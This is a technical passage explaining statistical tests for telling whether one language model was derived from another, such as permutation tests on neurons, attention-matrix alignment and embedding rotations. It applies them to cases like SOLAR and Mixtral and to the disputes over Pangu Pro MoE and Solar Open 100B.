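Zhu and colleagues' basic test relies on the arbitrary order of the neurons in a feed-forward block. Reordering the neurons, along with their weights, leaves the block's function unchanged, and ordinary training is equally likely to produce any of these orders. Two models trained separately will therefore have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance, while a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order.

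The test works like this:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the neurons of A at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle T times and count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar to B as the real A is.
4. Add one to the count and divide by T + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 99 shuffles, a real pair that ranks above every shuffled copy gets a p-value of 1/100. If the models are independent, the real A is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs. This holds whatever data the models trained on, and the tester doesn't need a collection of unrelated models to set the threshold.

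Smaller p-values would take many more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair the neurons in A one-to-one with those in B to maximize total similarity, then calculate the rank correlation between the paired positions. In related models, most neurons pair with the neuron in the same position. They use a standard formula to convert each layer's correlation into a p-value, and another to combine the p-values across layers.

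They tried both versions on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. In the shuffling test, every related pair got the lowest possible value, 0.01. With the shortcut, the values were too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The developers of Llemma, one of the related models, had started from Llama 2's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

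Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. The original LLaMA, which was trained independently, made predictions closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

### Matching neurons and layers when the shapes differ

A grown child may have more neurons or layers than its parent, so comparing position by position no longer works. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this situation, which uses the two input matrices in a Llama-style feed-forward block. The block multiplies the results of these matrices together, and each neuron has its own weights in both matrices.

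The tester runs some text through both models and pairs up their neurons twice, once using the outputs of one input matrix and once using the outputs of the other. If one block has fewer neurons, the tester pads it with zeros. The two pairings should match if the models are related and be independent if they are not. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the two pairings.

Zhu and colleagues have no proof that the result is an exact p-value, so they checked it on the 141 independent pairs among the same 21 models. The values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would, while every related pair again fell below the smallest number the computer could store. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with different random starts. At four points in training, the test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last value would be significant at the common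 threshold of 0.05, which is a good reason to use a much stricter threshold.

To match layers, the tester runs the same procedure on every pair of layers, one from each model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, which makes 896 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues accepted a match when the p-value was below 0.0001, so they would expect about 0.09 false matches if all the layers were unrelated. The test showed which layers Meta kept when it pruned the larger model, and that the 8,192 neurons kept in the first feed-forward block were spread across the original 14,336.

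Comparing a 32-layer parent with a 48-layer child would take 1,536 layer comparisons and produce about 0.15 false matches on average. Since the method compares every pair, it should show when two of the child's layers match the same parent layer. However, Zhu and colleagues tested it on pruned models and on StripedHyena, a hybrid model with some layers taken from Mistral 7B, but not on any enlarged model.

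In their closest experiment to widening, a robustness check on a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, they replaced a feed-forward block with a randomly initialized one twice as wide and trained the new block to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still linked the new blocks to Llama 2.

Exact copies of neurons pose a different problem, because each parent neuron has two equally good matches in the child, and the two pairings could include different copies. If the copy in each pairing were random in a model widened by HyperCloning, the correlation for the parent's neurons would fall from 1 to about 0.25. With thousands of neurons, that would still be far above chance.

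### Comparing attention matrices

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, use only the embedding matrix and the query and key matrices. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. For these tokens, compare every coordinate of one model's embeddings with every coordinate of the other's.
2. Choose the one-to-one pairing of coordinates with the highest total similarity, and note which pairs have opposite signs.
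3. Use the pairing to line up the query and key matrices, then score their similarity with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares the relationships among the rows of one matrix with the relationships among the rows of the other, so rotating or rescaling a matrix doesn't affect it.
4. Average the scores over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, score every combination and choose the best one-to-one pairing first.

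The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. One-to-one pairing should be able to detect a deepened model, but it would hide that layers were repeated. With SOLAR and Mistral 7B, for example, it would leave 16 of SOLAR's 48 layers unpaired.

Zeng and colleagues measured their method's false-positive rate on unrelated models. They compared every pair among ten models with about 7 billion parameters and every pair among ten with about 13 billion, 90 pairs in total. On a scale where identical models score 100, the pairs averaged 0.49 in the first group and 0.26 in the second, and the highest score was 1.5. They then tested 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change, and all of them scored higher than any unrelated pair.

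They report most results for related pairs as distances from the unrelated average, in standard deviations. Converting these back to the original scale shows how much training reduced the similarity. Most fine-tuned models score above 99. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from Qwen2.5 7B and then trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, scores about 38. Llama 3.2 1B, a heavily pruned descendant of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scores lowest, at about 4. That is still above 1.5, but by a much smaller margin than the other pairs.

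A perfect score on 150 pairs doesn't rule out errors. If the true false-positive rate were 3%, a sample of 90 independent comparisons would contain no false positives about 6% of the time. The actual comparisons weren't fully independent, since they involved only 20 models.

Ten of the related pairs involved growth, all of it by upcycling. Six of the ten upcycled models came from Llama 2 7B, and three of those six were fine-tuned versions of the other three. Upcycling is also the easiest form of growth for this method, because it copies the attention and embedding matrices unchanged and the method doesn't use the experts. None of the 60 pairs involved added layers or a wider running vector.

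Among the upcycled pairs, Mixtral scores about 67 against Mistral 7B, which strongly supports the reports that Mistral's developers upcycled Mixtral from Mistral 7B.

### HuRef and REEF

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. HuRef, which some of the same researchers developed, uses the direction of a model's parameters. *ImF* (2025) explains that this direction stays stable after pretraining. HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together and takes the cosine similarity of the products, which reduces the effect of differences that don't change what the model computes.

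*REEF* (2024) compares the vectors inside two models as they process the same text, rather than their weights. In the version that *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced, the tester gives both models 200 questions, records the vector at the last token in one of the middle layers, and scores the two sets of vectors with CKA. The models can have different widths because CKA compares the relationships among the 200 vectors in each set, not their individual coordinates.

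The table shows how many related pairs each method detected at a threshold that allows at most 1% false positives. With 90 unrelated pairs, this limit allows no false positives.

| Change to the parent (10 pairs each) | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Further pretraining | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Adding images, video or audio | 10 | 10 | 0 |
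| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| All 60 | 60 | 52 | 18 |

HuRef's main weakness is long further training, which almost every grown model undergoes. REEF's problem is that it gives unrelated models high scores too. In these tests, unrelated pairs averaged 42 among the smaller models and 47 among the larger ones, and a few scored above 95. For upcycled models, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one only 51% of the time, barely above chance.

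These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so other tests provide a useful comparison. *Beyond QA Matching* used 34 models to test whether REEF could pick out the right parent from a list. REEF ranked the parent first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. Zhang and Goldstein report that on LeaFBench, a benchmark for tests of this kind, REEF detected 63% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate and HuRef detected 94%. REEF therefore seems useful for narrowing down a list of candidate parents, but a high score alone is poor evidence that a candidate is the parent.

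### A test on a deepened model

SOLAR is the clearest example of a deepened model examined with one of these tests. Zhang and Goldstein compared its value matrices with those of Mistral 7B, layer by layer. The comparison showed that SOLAR was built from the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24. REEF produced only a blurred pattern on the same two models.

Their method begins with the embeddings, like AWM, but gets its false-positive rate from theory. It calculates the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For related models, the rotation should be close to a simple pairing of coordinates. For unrelated ones, it should look like a random rotation. Let n be the width and c the sum of the rotation's entries at the paired positions, which can be at most n. The p-value is then roughly

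p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is there because the method picks the best of n! possible pairings, and the best of so many will match even unrelated models fairly well.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a version of Qwen2.5 0.5B that they had retrained with a different vocabulary and entirely new embeddings. The model's width is 896, and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199, so the sum c must exceed √(2 × 5,199) ≈ 102 to count as evidence. After 3.3 billion tokens of retraining, c was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

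Numbers like these make coincidence an unrealistic explanation for a match. A false alarm would more likely come from a wrong assumption, for instance if the embeddings of unrelated models shared some structure that a random rotation lacks. The experiment with two seeds and two datasets is reassuring on this point, but its models had only 291 million parameters.

Zhang and Goldstein also ran the test on 25 other models, including two upcycled Qwen models and two that Meta made by pruning, and it found all the known relationships. They don't report a test on a widened model, though in principle the method should work on one. If the child's embeddings are two exact copies of the parent's, the rotation has entries of 1/√2 at the matching positions, so c would start at about 71% of the parent's width. How quickly training would reduce c is unknown.

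The SOLAR result has a similar gap. It doesn't show how much training the traces can survive, because SOLAR's developers didn't publish a token count for the training after growth. Falcon3-10B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens after growth, would be a more informative test.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. A few days later, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the paper described an "extraordinary correlation" between the two models.

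The method behind the claim measures how much the attention weights in each layer vary around their average, then compares the resulting profiles. Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, gives the correlation as 0.927. HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters. The Decoder reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a newsletter from the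 emerging-technology research project ETO, reports that a former Huawei employee said Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

The copyright notice is evidence about the code. A developer can run newly trained weights on borrowed code, so the notice is consistent with the weights being either newly trained or derived from another model.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how strongly the profiles of unrelated models correlate. Each profile contains only one number per layer for each type of matrix. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most language models, unrelated profiles will also correlate strongly. A correlation of 0.927 would be striking if unrelated models typically scored 0.3.

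Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method detected 99% of related pairs on LeaFBench at a 1% false-positive rate. But they note that the benchmark contains no enlarged models, and the allegation was about upcycling. In their own comparison of 25 models, they listed Pangu Pro MoE's origin as unclear.

Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can run the tests that compare matrices directly. But the weights don't contain a history of the training run. A series of early checkpoints is much easier to check than even a detailed denial.

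### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A similar allegation in January 2026 led to a different response. Upstage, the Korean company behind SOLAR 10.7B, had built Solar Open 100B for a government project to develop independent foundation models. Digital Today reports that Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another Korean AI company, posted on GitHub on 1 January that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The government was due to eliminate one of the project's five teams that month.

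The argument relied on high cosine similarity between the two models' layer normalization weights. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied that independent models commonly show this similarity, and the mathematics supports that. These weights are scale factors, which usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive. Take two unrelated lists of scale factors, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their expected cosine similarity is about

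1² / (1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

although the lists have nothing in common except their average. Subtracting the average from each list first would bring the similarity close to zero. So would a comparison with a third, unrelated model, in the sense that it would show 0.96 to be an ordinary score.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, or roughly 400,000 numbers, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The small share is a good reason not to base an accusation on those weights, but it doesn't show whether the other weights differ. That requires comparing them directly.

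Kim also pointed out that the two vocabularies had only about 80,000 entries in common, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000. That is 53% of the other model's roughly 150,000 entries, still below the 70% he described as normal for related tokenizers. But a different vocabulary doesn't rule out inherited weights. Zhang and Goldstein's retrained Qwen model had a different vocabulary from its parent, yet all its weights outside the embeddings came from the parent.

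Upstage's most useful evidence was the record of its training run. On 2 January, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while around 2,000 more watched online. Digital Today reports that many people in the AI community found the original accusation unpersuasive, and that a researcher at Kakao, another Korean company, publicly concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM-4.5-Air.

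Early checkpoints make inheritance easier to detect. A model that began with another model's weights should resemble its parent most at the first checkpoint and less as training continues. In an independent run, the similarity should stay at the level of unrelated models throughout training. An inspector with a series of checkpoints can therefore examine the trend instead of relying on a single score from the finished model.

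A log of the training loss can also help show whether a model was grown from a parent. A model that assigns equal probability to all 196,000 vocabulary entries has a loss of about ln(196,000) ≈ 12.2. A function-preserving child starts near its parent's loss, which for a language model of this size would be far lower. But a child with new embeddings might also start high, so the checkpoints are better evidence than the loss curve. The checkpoints and the log could both come from a different run from the one in question, and only checks like those in the previous section, such as regenerating the starting weights from a seed, can rule that out.

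### What a match leaves unknown

Even if a test links a model to a parent beyond reasonable doubt, the inspector still doesn't know how much compute training the parent took. The weights give the parent's size, N in the formula 6ND, but not the number of training tokens, D.

The inspector may also have found a relative that isn't the parent. Neither Zhu and colleagues' test nor Zhang and Goldstein's can tell a parent from a sibling. Granite 34B Code would probably match its sibling, the released 20-billion-parameter Granite model. An inspector who mistook that model for the parent would count about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP of inherited compute instead of 1.9 × 10²³.

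It can also be unclear which model came from which. If a model with 3 billion parameters matches one with 8 billion, the larger may have been grown from the smaller, or the smaller pruned from the larger. Release dates may settle the question, and so may repeated layers in the larger model, since pruning would not create them.

These comparisons require the candidate parent's weights. This is a minor obstacle for public models, since at 30 seconds per comparison, one graphics card could check a model against 10,000 candidates in about three and a half days. If the developer never released the parent checkpoint, the inspector has only the traces left in the child. Those traces are strongest in a recently grown model and may have vanished from one that trained for a long time after it was grown.

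A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, particularly if the developer had a reason to hide the parent, because deliberate disguise can weaken a test. If a model grew by adding layers or width, a negative is hard to interpret even when nobody tried to disguise the parent. Published error rates come almost entirely from models that kept their shape, shrank or became mixtures of experts, so nobody yet knows how often these tests would miss a parent after depth up-scaling or widening followed by a trillion tokens of further training.
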